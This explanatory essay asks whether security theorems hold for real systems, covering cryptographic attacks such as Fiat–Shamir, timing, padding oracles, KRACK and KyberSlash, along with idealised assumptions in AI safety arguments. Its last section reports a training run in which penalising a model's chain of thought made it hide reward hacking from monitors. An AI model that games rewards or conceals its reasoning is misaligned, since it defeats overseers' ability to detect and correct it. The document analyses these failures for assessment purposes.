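Khovratovich and colleagues showed that such a circuit exists for every choice of hash function. They also showed that, for any circuit C and any output, an attacker can write a second circuit that computes the same function as C and prove that it gave that output, whether or not it did. Suppose C checks that a batch of payments is valid. The attacker's version would also reject an invalid batch if anyone ran it, but the attacker could still produce an accepted proof that the batch is valid. Reviewers would have to inspect how the program is written, because they could not detect the attack by testing what it computes.

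### Which systems were exposed, and what their developers can do

The main attack requires the attacker to choose the program after learning which hash function the system uses. The program must also have enough layers to compute both the commitment and the hash. Khovratovich and colleagues also gave versions in which the program does not depend on the particular hash function, but these need either very deep circuits or further assumptions.

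Deployments were therefore exposed if they combined GKR with Fiat–Shamir and accepted sufficiently deep programs from untrusted people. Some proof systems built for blockchains use this combination. A service that only proves one program, written by honest developers, does not let an attacker choose the program. The interactive version of GKR is also unaffected, because a circuit cannot compute a challenge that the verifier has not yet picked.

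Forbidding programs that contain the hash function would stop the attack described above, but it would also rule out recursive proofs. In a recursive proof, the program being proved is a verifier for an earlier proof, so it has to compute the Fiat–Shamir hash. Blockchain developers use recursion to combine many proofs into one. They cannot prove the combined system secure in the random-oracle model, because the inner verifier would need a description of the oracle.

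Another countermeasure is to make the hash too deep for any permitted circuit to compute. Polyhedra, whose Expander software uses GKR, did this by hashing the first commitment many times. An attacker can't save layers by supplying the intermediate results as part of w, because that changes the commitment and therefore the results. This countermeasure blocks the known attack, but the proof for a real hash function is still missing.

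Experts disagree about how serious the attack is. In *How to prove false statements? (Part 1)*, Green calls it real but "wildly contrived". Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) quotes the cryptographer Eylon Yogev, who believes someone could easily use it to steal money. Both descriptions are fair, because the circuit is strange but an attacker who can choose the program can submit a strange one.

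Later work has looked at how far the problem extends. Fenzi studies the limits of Fiat–Shamir for R1CS, a common way of writing a computation as a list of equations. Other researchers had shown that an older framework for building short proofs fails with certain components. But Guan and Yogev (2025), in *Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir*, found that no single attack succeeds for every choice of components, so a careful choice might still make the framework secure.

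### What remains of the case for random oracles

Koblitz and Menezes defend random oracles by arguing that there is no evidence that protocols are weaker in practice because their proofs need one. Their general objection to changing a protocol for the sake of its proof also applies here, since avoiding the oracle often means a more complicated protocol or a stronger assumption. They give several examples in which this introduced new weaknesses.

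The proof for Boneh and Boyen's signature scheme needs no random oracle, but it assumes that a problem remains hard even when the attacker receives extra information related to the secret key. An attacker who collects enough signatures can use such information to find the key faster than in a similar, older scheme whose proof uses a random oracle. Some efficient schemes have no proof without a random oracle.

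Most of this defence still holds after the 2025 attack. Koblitz and Menezes drew their evidence mainly from encryption, signatures and key agreement, where honest parties do not run the attacker's programs. A Falcon signer hashes a message but never runs it, so an attacker who submits the code of SHAKE256 as a message gets only a signature on that code. Falcon's hash function can therefore keep its "tested only" mark.

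Until 2025, though, defenders could also say that the known failures came from protocols designed to fail. Bellare and Rogaway expected a well-chosen hash function to work in any protocol that did not deliberately anticipate it. Nobody designed GKR to anticipate a hash function, but a protocol that accepts arbitrary programs will accept one that contains the hash. Whether the system is independent of its hash function then depends on its inputs, which the attacker may control.

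### Three questions about any idealised part

The dispute over hash functions suggests three questions for an assessor to ask whenever a theorem contains an idealised part:

- Can someone name the real component that takes its place, down to the version?
- Can an adversary or an optimiser exploit structure that the real component has and the ideal one lacks?
- Is there a known case in which this substitution fails?

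If nobody can name the component, the row should read "different", because there is nothing to examine. It should also read "different" if someone can exploit the component in this deployment, or if a known failure could occur there. Otherwise "tested only" is fair. A hash function's mark therefore depends on the system that uses it. SHA-256 would get "tested only" in an ordinary signature scheme, but "different" in a GKR system that accepts deep programs from anyone.

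The second question includes optimisers because many AI systems contain a process that searches for high scores. Gradient descent, the usual training method, reinforces behaviour that scores well, even if the score is high only because of an error in the scoring component. It can therefore find the same weaknesses that an attacker would look for, without any intent to cheat.

**Exact Bayesian inference.** Some theorems about AI agents assume that the agent assigns a probability to every hypothesis it considers and updates these probabilities exactly by Bayes' rule. In a deployed agent, a neural network or a sampling program would approximate the calculation, and for many proposals nobody has yet specified which. Even a specified approximation can differ from exact inference in ways that matter. Exact updating never reduces the probability of the true hypothesis to zero, but a program that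 keeps only the thousand most likely hypotheses can discard it permanently. A planner that searches for the action with the highest predicted value will tend to pick actions whose value the approximation has overestimated. This idealisation should usually be labelled "different" at the start.

**Training that reaches the optimum.** The theorem is about weights that achieve the best possible score, but the real system uses whatever weights training produced. Weights that fall short by 0.1% on average can still fail completely on one input in a thousand, and an adversary can look for that input. In theory, a Go program that learned to play perfectly by playing against itself would have no weaknesses for an opponent to exploit. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in more than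 97% of games. Human experts could learn the same strategy and win with it.

**A judge whose errors are random.** In training by debate, two AI systems argue and a judge picks the winner. If the judge errs in 10% of its judgments, independently each time, a majority vote over 15 judgments is wrong only about once in 30,000 debates. If the judge always errs on the same 10% of questions, the majority vote is still wrong 10% of the time. Debaters who train to win can make this worse by learning which arguments mislead the judge and using them. An assessor can identify the judge, such as a particular model and prompt or a group of people with written instructions, and measure its error rate on ordinary debates, but this does not establish the error rate after the debaters have trained against the judge. The row should therefore read "different" until someone has tested the judge against debaters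 who are trying to exploit it.

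## Working out what a proved bound is worth

A theorem can match the deployed system in every other row of the table and still have a bound too weak to matter. For a scheme with a reduction, checking this takes one division:

work to break the scheme ≥ (work to solve the hard problem) ÷ (loss of the reduction).

Work means running time divided by the chance of success, so an attack that takes 2⁷⁰ steps and succeeds once in 1,024 tries counts as 2⁸⁰ work. If solving the problem takes 2¹¹² work and the loss is 2³¹, the theorem rules out attacks that take less than 2⁸¹ work. The guarantee can be weaker than people thought because they ignored the loss or overestimated the problem's difficulty.

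### Two proofs for one RSA signature scheme

In full-domain-hash RSA, the signer hashes a message m to a number H(m) below the modulus N and uses a secret exponent d to compute the signature σ = H(m)ᵈ mod N. Anyone can use the public exponent e to check that σᵉ = H(m) (mod N). The scheme's security proofs treat H as a random oracle.

The reduction is given a number y and must find x with xᵉ = y (mod N), using a forger as a subroutine. Like the reduction for Falcon+, it must answer signature requests without the secret key, so it chooses hash values that it can sign. When the forger queries the hash of m, the reduction picks a random r and returns rᵉ, which makes r a valid signature on m. A forgery on m would only give back r, which the reduction already has, so Bellare and Rogaway's original reduction picks one hash query at random and returns y instead. If the forger signs that message,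 the signature is x.

Suppose a forger does 2⁸⁰ work, with 2⁶⁰ hash queries and 2³⁰ signatures from the owner. The reduction picks the right query about once in 2⁶⁰ runs, so it inverts RSA with about 2¹⁴⁰ work. This contradicts the hardness assumption only if inverting RSA is assumed to take more work than that. The usual estimate for a 2,048-bit key is 2¹¹², so the proof does not exclude this forger. In the slides for the talk *Another Look at Provable Security*, Menezes (2012) calculated that the signer would need a modulus of at least 4,000 bits, and added that no one would take such a recommendation seriously.

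In 2000 Coron published a better proof for the same scheme. Forgers can compute hashes on their own machines but need the owner for each signature, so they get far fewer signatures than hashes. Coron's reduction answers most hash queries with rᵉ and a small random fraction with y·rᵉ. It cannot sign messages in that fraction and must restart if the forger requests one, but a forgery σ on such a message reveals x = σ/r. If the fraction is one in 2³⁰, the reduction can answer all 2³⁰ signature requests with probability about 1/2.72, and the forgery is then on a useful message with probability 2⁻³⁰. The loss is 2.72 × 2³⁰, or about 2³¹.

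Katz and Wang removed nearly all of the loss by changing the scheme slightly. Their signer hashes each message together with one bit, chosen at random once per message, and includes the bit in the signature. For every message, the reduction can sign with one value of the bit and compute x from a forgery that uses the other. The forger uses that other value half the time.

| Scheme and proof | Loss | Inverting RSA must cost about | Is a 2,048-bit key enough? |
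|---|---|---|---|
| Full-domain hash, Bellare and Rogaway | 2⁶⁰ | 2¹⁴⁰ | No |
| Full-domain hash, Coron | 2³¹ | 2¹¹¹ | Yes, by a factor of about 1.5 |
| One-bit variant, Katz and Wang | 2 | 2⁸¹ | Yes |

At 2,048 bits, the first proof still rules out some forgers. Each hash query takes at least one step, so a forger who takes T steps makes at most T queries. If the forger succeeds almost every time, the loss is at most T, and the proof rules the forger out whenever T × T is below 2¹¹², or T is below 2⁵⁶. But 2⁵⁶ steps are feasible. A machine built in 1998 could try all 2⁵⁶ keys of the old DES cipher in about nine days.

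### A random number generator whose theorem excludes nobody

The Blum-Blum-Shub generator stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits. It repeatedly squares a number modulo N, where N is the product of two secret primes, and outputs the lowest bit of each result. It has been proved that any method for telling the output from coin flips can be turned into a method for factoring N. People have often cited this theorem as a reason to trust the generator.

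To apply the bound, suppose the generator uses a 1,024-bit N, which takes about 2⁸⁰ work to factor by the estimate in Menezes's slides. Suppose also that it produces ten million bits and an attacker can tell them from coin flips with an advantage of 1%.

1. Replace the output bits with coin flips one at a time. The attacker's 1% advantage disappears over ten million replacements, so at least one of them accounts for 10⁻⁹ of it. This yields a way to predict one bit slightly better than chance, with an advantage of about 10⁻⁹.
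2. A single prediction that weak is nearly useless, so the reduction takes a majority vote. Detecting a bias of 10⁻⁹ takes about 10¹⁸ votes, or 2⁶⁰, because the number of votes grows with the square of the precision.
3. The reduction uses these votes to find a square root modulo N, roughly one bit at a time, and needs about 1,024 = 2¹⁰ rounds.

The loss is therefore at least 2⁷⁰, and dividing 2⁸⁰ by it leaves at most 2¹⁰. The theorem excludes only attackers who take fewer than about a thousand steps, which is too few to read ten million bits.

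Some users also take more than one bit per squaring to save time. RFC 4086, an internet guideline on randomness, permits about log₂ of the modulus length, which is ten bits here. Taking ten bits raises the loss by a further factor of ten thousand or more, so the theorem would exclude only attackers that finish in less than one step. In their second paper on provable security, Koblitz and Menezes did a similar calculation for recommended sizes and also found that the theorem excludes no feasible attacker.

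With the small modulus, the theorem doesn't guarantee security against 2⁸⁰ work, though the generator may still be secure. Its users could restore the guarantee by choosing an N that takes 2¹⁵⁰ work to factor, but this requires a modulus of well over 4,000 bits and one slow squaring for every bit of output.

### How much a loose proof is worth

Defenders of loose proofs can fairly reply that even a loose proof rules out structural flaws, because attacks that exploit them usually take little computation. If a signer raised the message to the power d without hashing it first, anyone could combine the signatures on two messages, with a single multiplication, into a valid signature on their product. Even Bellare and Rogaway's proof rules out every forger that takes fewer than 2⁵⁶ steps, so it guarantees that full-domain hash has no shortcut of this kind.

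The loss also often comes from the proof technique. Coron cut it from 2⁶⁰ to 2³¹ without changing the scheme, so most of the original loss did not reflect a real weakness. Katz and Wang's extra bit suggests the same, since it is hard to see how one bit could make forgery 2³⁰ times harder. Another standard reply on Menezes's list is to base the security proof on an easier problem, as the 2025 proof for Falcon+ did with its many-target assumption. This moves the loss into the assumption, and someone then has to judge whether the new problem is as hard as the old one.

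The last item on Menezes's list is the "nightmare scenario", in which the scheme is insecure but nobody has found the attack yet. The slides then give an example where an attack matches the loss exactly. A message authentication code lets two people who share a secret key tag their messages so that nobody else can forge a valid tag. Suppose a code is secure for a single pair of users, and n pairs use it. The natural reduction guesses which pair the attacker will target and is right with probability 1/n, so the loss is a factor of n.

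With 80-bit keys and 2²⁰ pairs, the proof guarantees only that an attack requires 2⁶⁰ work. The attacker gets every pair to tag the same message and then computes the tag of that message under 2⁶⁰ trial keys. Since 2²⁰ of the 2⁸⁰ possible keys are in use, about one of the trial keys will belong to a pair. The attack therefore takes 2⁶⁰ work instead of 2⁸⁰. Several published protocols have the same loss, and Menezes notes that attacks of this type work on them.

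One countermeasure is to include in every tag a string unique to the session, so that the attacker can no longer test one trial key against all the users at once. The best proof for the repaired version still has a loss of n, so a reader could not tell from the two theorems alone which scheme is broken and which is repaired.

This suggests that when the key size does not cover a loss, an assessor can identify the number the loss depends on, such as the number of users, hash queries or signatures, and search for an attack that gets stronger as that number grows. In the authentication case, the loss depended on the number of users, and the attack collected tags from many of them. If specialists have searched for such an attack and found none, the assessor can record that as evidence from testing, separate from the number that the theorem supports.

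Designers don't always treat losses consistently. Menezes describes how the cryptographer Boyen compared three identity-based encryption schemes, which use a person's name or e-mail address as the public key. The loss grows at least as fast as the number of hash queries in the first scheme, its square in the second and its cube in the third. With 2⁶⁰ queries, the losses are at least 2⁶⁰, 2¹²⁰ and 2¹⁸⁰. Boyen used these differences to rank the schemes and advised against the one with the cubic loss. But an internet standard he co-wrote for the other two doesn't recommend larger keys to make up for their losses, which is odd if losses are serious enough to choose between schemes.

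### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

All these calculations start from an estimate of how hard a problem is, based on the best published attacks. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Careful programming does not avoid these weaknesses, because they lie in the mathematics itself. The companies had reported them to the US government, and on 2 December the National Security Agency advised operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster.

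The two companies say that the public is in no immediate danger and that NIST's post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses. Both now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had previously planned.

They did not name the affected algorithms or give the cost of an attack, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised assuming that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid but saw no immediate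 threat.

If RSA is among the affected systems, the figure of 2¹¹² for a 2,048-bit key is too high, and nobody outside a small group knows by how much. The bound from Coron's proof falls by the same factor as the work needed to invert RSA. If inverting RSA takes 2¹⁰⁰ operations, the proof rules out only forgers that use fewer than about 2⁶⁹, and if it takes 2⁸⁰, only those that use fewer than about 2⁴⁹. For now, an assessor should write "2¹¹² against attacks published before December 2026" in the bound row and not rely on the figure for signatures or secrets that have to stay safe for years.

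Falcon relies on a lattice problem, so the December findings do not affect it. In November 2026, however, Anthropic posted quantum algorithms that solve certain structured lattice problems faster than experts had thought possible. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the speed-up appears when the degree, a measure of the lattice's size, is extremely large. NIST's lattice schemes use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024, and no practical attack on them exists. Ryan recommends that cryptographers reassess the key strengths, including those of Falcon's forthcoming standard, but that users do nothing for now, because rushing to change keys could introduce mistakes.

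### Why the size of a refutation matters

Anthropic's lattice result is one of several in 2026 that overturned beliefs about hard problems, and their effects at practical input sizes differ greatly. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. Textbook methods take about n² steps for 3SUM and about n³ for shortest paths. For decades, researchers worked from the hypothesis that no method has a smaller exponent, and used it to argue that many other problems are hard too.

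The evidence was mostly that many people had tried to do better and failed. A draft from two years earlier, published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), conceded that this is not mathematical evidence. It also noted that 3SUM lacks the support behind the more famous belief that P ≠ NP, where a fast method for one problem would solve every problem in a vast class.

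In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, using an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude had discovered. The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a billion numbers, n²/n¹·⁹⁹⁹² is about 1.017, so the new 3SUM method would save less than 2% of the steps. Halving the steps would take a list of 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. These figures overstate the benefit because they leave out constant factors that Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous.

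The 3SUM hypothesis is false as a statement about exponents, but n² has hardly changed as an estimate of the work needed for a billion numbers. If a scheme had relied on 3SUM at that size, the refutation would have reduced its security by about 0.02 bits. If the work needed to invert RSA fell from 2¹¹² to 2⁸⁰ steps, a scheme relying on it would lose 32 bits. The assumption in a security guarantee should therefore name a size and an amount of work, such as "inverting RSA with a 2,048-bit key takes at least 2¹¹² steps".

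Some refutations do not come with a usable number. Also in October, Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables, must grow at least like 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c above zero. The notation o(n) means that the exponent eventually drops below any fixed fraction of n, but it does not specify how large n has to be before this happens. Someone would have to work through the algorithm's constants to learn the effect on a puzzle with 200 variables.

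At the other extreme, an attack may run on an ordinary computer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack from July that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The attack finishes in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so, as *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out, anyone can easily check it by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. The same project also improved the attacks on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but only on versions with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher. An attack, like a safety guarantee, may cover only a simplified system, and here that limit protects the people who use the real cipher.

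The first version of an attack is rarely the best. Within days of the 3SUM announcement, others had found small improvements. By mid-November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) had given a much simpler method. It also refuted the corresponding hypothesis for sums of five, seven or any larger odd number of terms, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed as open a few weeks earlier. A small refutation can therefore be a good reason to choose a larger safety margin, even if it doesn't change today's numbers.

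A failed assumption does not always break what people built on it. A reduction works in one direction only, so a solution to the underlying problem need not give an attack on the scheme. For example, problems equivalent to 3SUM now have faster algorithms, but for finding three points on a line among n points in the plane, researchers know only that a fast algorithm would also solve 3SUM quickly. They have therefore lost their reason to believe this problem is hard, without gaining a faster way to solve it. *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) restores many such hardness arguments by basing them on a different hypothesis. Full-domain-hash RSA, by contrast, would break if its assumption failed, because anyone who can invert RSA can sign any message.

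### Putting in the deployed values

Any guarantee can be checked the same way, by inserting the deployed system's values and seeing whether the result still excludes anything. If it doesn't, the bound is vacuous. The values should cover the whole period of use. For example, randomised smoothing has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate for an image, so a service that certifies a million images a day could issue a thousand false certificates daily without contradicting the theorem.

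Learning theory has many bounds that need this treatment, including those for agents that stay close to a trusted base policy. One common type limits regret, which is how much worse a learner does in total than the best fixed strategy it could have followed. Suppose each decision costs between 0 and 1. For a learner that chooses among K strategies over T decisions, a standard method guarantees

regret ≤ √(T ln K / 2).

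With 10 strategies and a million decisions, the limit is about 1,073, or 0.1% per decision. This is a strong result if the decisions are about which advertisement to show. If a cost of 1 stands for a fatal accident, the theorem allows up to about 1,073 more fatal accidents than the best strategy would have caused.

Now suppose the strategies are all programs of a million bits, so that K = 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the learner makes 10,000 decisions. The formula gives a bound of about 58,900, but regret can't exceed 10,000 even if every decision is as bad as possible. The bound is vacuous until the learner has made about 347,000 decisions.

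Sample bounds limit how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data. For a model chosen from a set of K candidates using m independent examples, a basic version states that, except with probability δ,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

A small neural network with a million 16-bit weights has K = 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. With a million training examples, the added term is about 2.35. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound holds even if the network is wrong every time. Like the loss in an RSA proof, the weakness of this bound is no evidence that the network is bad, and networks of this size often do well on new data.

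A simpler argument gives a much tighter bound here. If the developers set aside 10,000 examples that they don't use to train or choose the model, there is only one candidate to test, so K = 1. With δ = 0.001, the added term falls to 0.019, and the true error rate is at most 1.9 percentage points above the measured one. This bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test examples, so it does not cover inputs chosen by an adversary.

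## Finding behaviour that the model leaves out

In the encryption game, an attacker who sends a ciphertext c to the decryption algorithm learns only the result D(c), which is either a message or an error. A real machine also takes some time t to produce the result, and even a very strong bound proved for the game gives no assurance against an attacker who can measure t.

The omission is harmless if someone who knows only c and D(c) could generate times with the same distribution as the real ones, for example because decryption always takes exactly one millisecond. An attacker who can't measure the times could then generate them and run the timing attack on those. Any successful timing attack would therefore give a successful attack inside the game, which the theorem rules out. This argument fails if t also depends on the secret key. For anything else the model omits, an assessor can likewise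 ask whether an outsider could have produced the same observation without knowing the secret.

### Timing attacks on secret exponents

Security arguments for RSA and Diffie–Hellman assumed an attacker who sees a computation's inputs and outputs, but not how long it takes. Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that this timing can reveal the entire key.

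The machine computes yˣ mod n, where the attacker knows y and n, and x is the secret. A simple program goes through the bits of x one at a time, squaring a running value at every step and also multiplying by y if the bit is 1. The time each multiplication takes depends slightly on the numbers being multiplied, and an attacker who knows the program can work out how long it should take.

Suppose the attacker has timed the computation for many values of y and already knows the first few bits of x. For each possible value of the next bit, the attacker calculates how long that step would have taken for every y and subtracts this from the recorded times. Subtracting the times for a correct guess removes some of the variation, while subtracting those for a wrong guess adds unrelated variation. The attacker therefore keeps the guess that leaves the smaller variance and repeats the process for the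 following bit.

Kocher tested this on a 256-bit exponent, using the RSAREF software library on a 120 MHz Pentium. A computation took about 0.42 seconds, with a standard deviation of 235 microseconds. RSAREF handles two bits per step, so each step accounts for less than 1% of the variance. With 250 timings, the correct guess for a step reduced the variance more than an incorrect one in 2,168 of 2,450 trials, or 88%. An occasional mistake doesn't ruin the attack, because later guesses then stop reducing the variance, which tells the attacker to go back. The attacker's calculations take about four times as much work as the victim's.

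Random delays are a poor defence against timing attacks because the number of timings an attacker needs grows only with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, 1,000 timings are enough when the times have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. Adding delays with a standard deviation of one second would raise this to ten million, which is still a low security level, and would slow every operation by several seconds. Kocher preferred blinding, in which the machine first multiplies y by a secret random number and corrects the result afterwards, so the attacker no longer knows which numbers the machine is multiplying. He noted that even blinding does not provably prevent timing attacks.

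### Padding errors in TLS

The TLS protocol, originally called SSL, protects web traffic. In its older versions, the sender attached an authentication code to each message, padded the result to a whole number of blocks, and encrypted it in a mode called CBC. Krawczyk proved in 2001 that attaching the code before encrypting with CBC is secure, and assured users that existing implementations were safe. As Koblitz and Menezes recount, the proof left out the padding and assumed a fresh random starting value for every packet, and attackers later exploited both simplifications.

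Vaudenay described the padding problem in 2002. In CBC mode, the receiver recovers a block of plaintext as

P = B(C) ⊕ C′,

where C is the ciphertext block, C′ is the one before it, and B is the cipher's decryption of a single block. If an attacker combines the last byte of C′ with a guess g, the last byte of P changes by the same g. In TLS, a final byte of 0 is valid padding. So when the receiver accepts the padding, the original byte was almost certainly g. At most 256 guesses reveal one byte, and the attacker can then work backwards through the block. All this requires is a way to tell whether the receiver objected to the padding or to the authentication code.

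In 2003 Canvel, Hiltgen, Vaudenay and Vuagnoux made this attack work against TLS, which had seemed safe because it encrypted its error messages and ended the session after any error. They told the errors apart by timing, since a receiver that rejected the padding did not go on to check the message authentication code. They targeted e-mail programs, which log in repeatedly with the same password, so each new session allowed another guess. They recovered a password in less than an hour.

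TLS 1.1, published in 2006, required receivers to check the authentication code even after bad padding. Receivers treated such a message as having no padding, so they had slightly more data to process and took slightly longer. The designers knew about this difference in time but thought it too small to exploit. In 2011 Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton proved the scheme secure, but warned that their proof might not apply if a receiver revealed the cause of a failure. Two years later AlFardan and Paterson used the time difference, which was less than a microsecond, in an attack called Lucky Thirteen. The basic version needed about 2²³ (eight million) sessions to recover one block from a nearby server.

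AlFardan and Paterson pointed out that their attack did not contradict the 2011 theorem. The theorem's condition about errors had been published, so anyone comparing the simplified system with the deployed one could have included that condition as a row in a comparison table and asked an engineer to measure how long the deployed system took to reject messages.

The security of CBC mode also depended on a random starting value. TLS 1.0 instead reused the last ciphertext block of one packet as the starting value for the next, so an eavesdropper knew it in advance. Duong and Rizzo exploited this in their 2011 BEAST attack. TLS 1.3 dropped CBC mode in 2018.

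### Acting too early in SSH and twice in Wi-Fi

SSH is a protocol for logging in to remote computers. In 2002 Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre proved that several repaired versions of its encryption were secure. In their model, the decryption algorithm receives a complete packet and returns a message or an error. A real receiver gets a stream of bytes and has to work out where each packet ends. The packet's length is encrypted, so the receiver decrypts the first block, reads the length, waits for that many bytes, and only then checks the authentication code.

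Albrecht, Paterson and Watson exploited this order in 2009. Their attacker copies a ciphertext block from earlier traffic and sends it as the start of a new packet. The receiver decrypts it and treats the first 32 bits as a length. The attacker then sends more data, a little at a time, until the check fails and the connection closes. The attacker learns the length from the amount of data sent and can then use it to calculate 32 bits of the original plaintext.

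OpenSSH rejected implausible lengths, which made the attack less likely to succeed but also gave the attacker another signal. Against OpenSSH, the attack recovered 14 bits with probability 2⁻¹⁴ and 32 bits with probability 2⁻¹⁸, and each failed attempt ended the connection. The attack also applied to one of the versions proved secure in 2002, because the model used in the proof did not include incomplete packets. Koblitz and Menezes describe a similar omission in models of encryption. In the usual game, the attacker submits a whole plaintext, but a smart card may encrypt one block at a time. Joux, Martinet and Valette showed that CBC is insecure if the attacker can choose each block after seeing the previous ciphertext.

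In the Wi-Fi case, a 2005 proof left out the moment when a device starts using its key. A device joining a network protected by WPA2 exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a session key. The proof established that the key stays secret and that both sides confirm each other's identity. After the third message, the device installs the key and replies with the fourth. When that reply was lost, the access point sent the third message again, and many devices reinstalled the same key and reset their packet counter.

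The counter is supposed to give every packet a different keystream, the string of bits that hides its contents. After a reset, two packets share a keystream. Combining their ciphertexts cancels the keystream and leaves the two plaintexts combined, so an attacker who knows one plaintext can read the other. In 2017 Vanhoef and Piessens caused resets deliberately by blocking the fourth message, an attack they called KRACK. Every device they tested was vulnerable to some version of it. Some Android and Linux clients had already erased the key from memory, so they installed a key of all zeros instead. The attack never revealed the negotiated key, so both proved properties still held.

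### KyberSlash

Designers now know that timing can leak secrets, but such leaks are still easy to miss. Kyber, which NIST has standardised as ML-KEM, lets two parties agree on a key that quantum computers should not be able to find. The receiving device decrypts a ciphertext, encrypts the result again and compares the new ciphertext with the original. If they differ, the device produces a fake key that looks like a real one, so the sender should learn nothing from a malformed ciphertext. The reference code was also written to avoid branches and memory accesses that depend on secrets.

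Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025) found in *KyberSlash* that the code still divided secret-dependent numbers by 3,329, and that some compiler settings turned this into an instruction whose running time varies with the number being divided. They found two vulnerable places. One is in the decoding of the decrypted message, and they used it to recover the secret key on a Raspberry Pi 2 in all 10 experiments, each taking two to four hours. The other is in the encryption routine, and they used it to recover the key on a small microcontroller within four minutes in all 10 experiments.

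The division in the encryption routine is harmless when a sender runs it, because its result becomes part of a public ciphertext. But the receiver runs the same routine on a message it has just decrypted, and an attacker can tell from the division's timing whether a malformed ciphertext decrypted to the expected message. A review of the sender alone would miss this leak, so assessors need to check every use of a component separately.

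### A search procedure

Comparing what the model allows with what the machine does could have exposed the missing behaviour in all of these cases. An assessor can do this in five steps:

1. Write down everything the model lets the attacker see and do. For most theorems this takes a few lines.
2. Follow a real message, key or training example through the deployed system until the system deletes it. List every output, every input, every change of state and every moment at which the system acts.
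3. Cross out the entries that the model already contains.
4. For each remaining entry, name who could observe it and who could influence it, including other programs on the same machine.
5. Find out whether the entry depends on anything it should not. Change the secret, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the observation changes.

| Kind of entry | What to ask the engineers | Example missing from a proof | Who could use it |
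|---|---|---|---|
| Output | What can people measure besides the result? | Running time in Kyber | Anyone who can send ciphertexts and time the replies |
| Input | What can arrive malformed, incomplete or repeated? | Altered padding in TLS | Anyone who can change traffic on the network |
| State change | What does the system install, reset or reuse? | Packet counter in Wi-Fi | Anyone in radio range who can block messages |
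| Moment | What does the system do before a check is complete? | Reading the length field in SSH | Anyone who can insert data into the connection |

The assessor should also look at entries in combination. The TLS attackers, for example, altered an input and timed an output. Altering the input would not have helped them if every rejection had taken the same time.

Software can do part of the fifth step. Bernstein and colleagues modified Valgrind, a tool that analyses programs as they run, to flag variable-time instructions that operate on secret data. They ran it on more than 1,000 implementations of cryptographic algorithms and found several other potential vulnerabilities. But this tool only checks for timing leaks, so a clean result doesn't rule out leaks through power use or error messages.

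Each fix should be followed by a new search, because it changes what the machine does. Koblitz and Menezes give the example of a program that performs dummy steps so that a 0 in the key takes as long as a 1. An attacker who can disturb the device can then cause an error during one step. If the output is still correct, the step was a dummy and the bit is 0. Koblitz and Menezes are also sceptical of leakage-resilient cryptography, whose security proofs assume that a device leaks at most a set amount of information, because nobody can be sure that a real device stays within that limit.

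Searching for new ways to violate the stated property can miss attacks if the property itself is too narrow. The standard definition of a secure signature, from 1984, rules out forging Alice's signature but not creating a new key under which her existing signature also passes as Bob's. In 2015 researchers found that this weakness in a draft protocol of Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates for websites, would have let an attacker obtain a valid certificate for any website. The developers fixed the protocol before deploying it.

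### Training pressure on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text, called the chain of thought (CoT), for signs of misbehaviour. Suppose a theorem limits how much harm a monitored model can do, assuming that training never rewards or penalises the reasoning. In the system the theorem covers, a grader receives only the final answer, and training uses its score to adjust the weights. In a deployed training system, many programs may compute scores, and any of them could receive the reasoning by mistake.

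*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a mistake at Google, where a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Over the course of training, the model's use of words related to hacking fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

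In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement during this run. But if the signs of hacking fairly measure how often it happened, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (0.364 × 1.26 ÷ 0.112 ≈ 4.1). A guarantee that assumed no training pressure on reasoning would no longer have applied, and the people relying on it would have seen only encouraging numbers.

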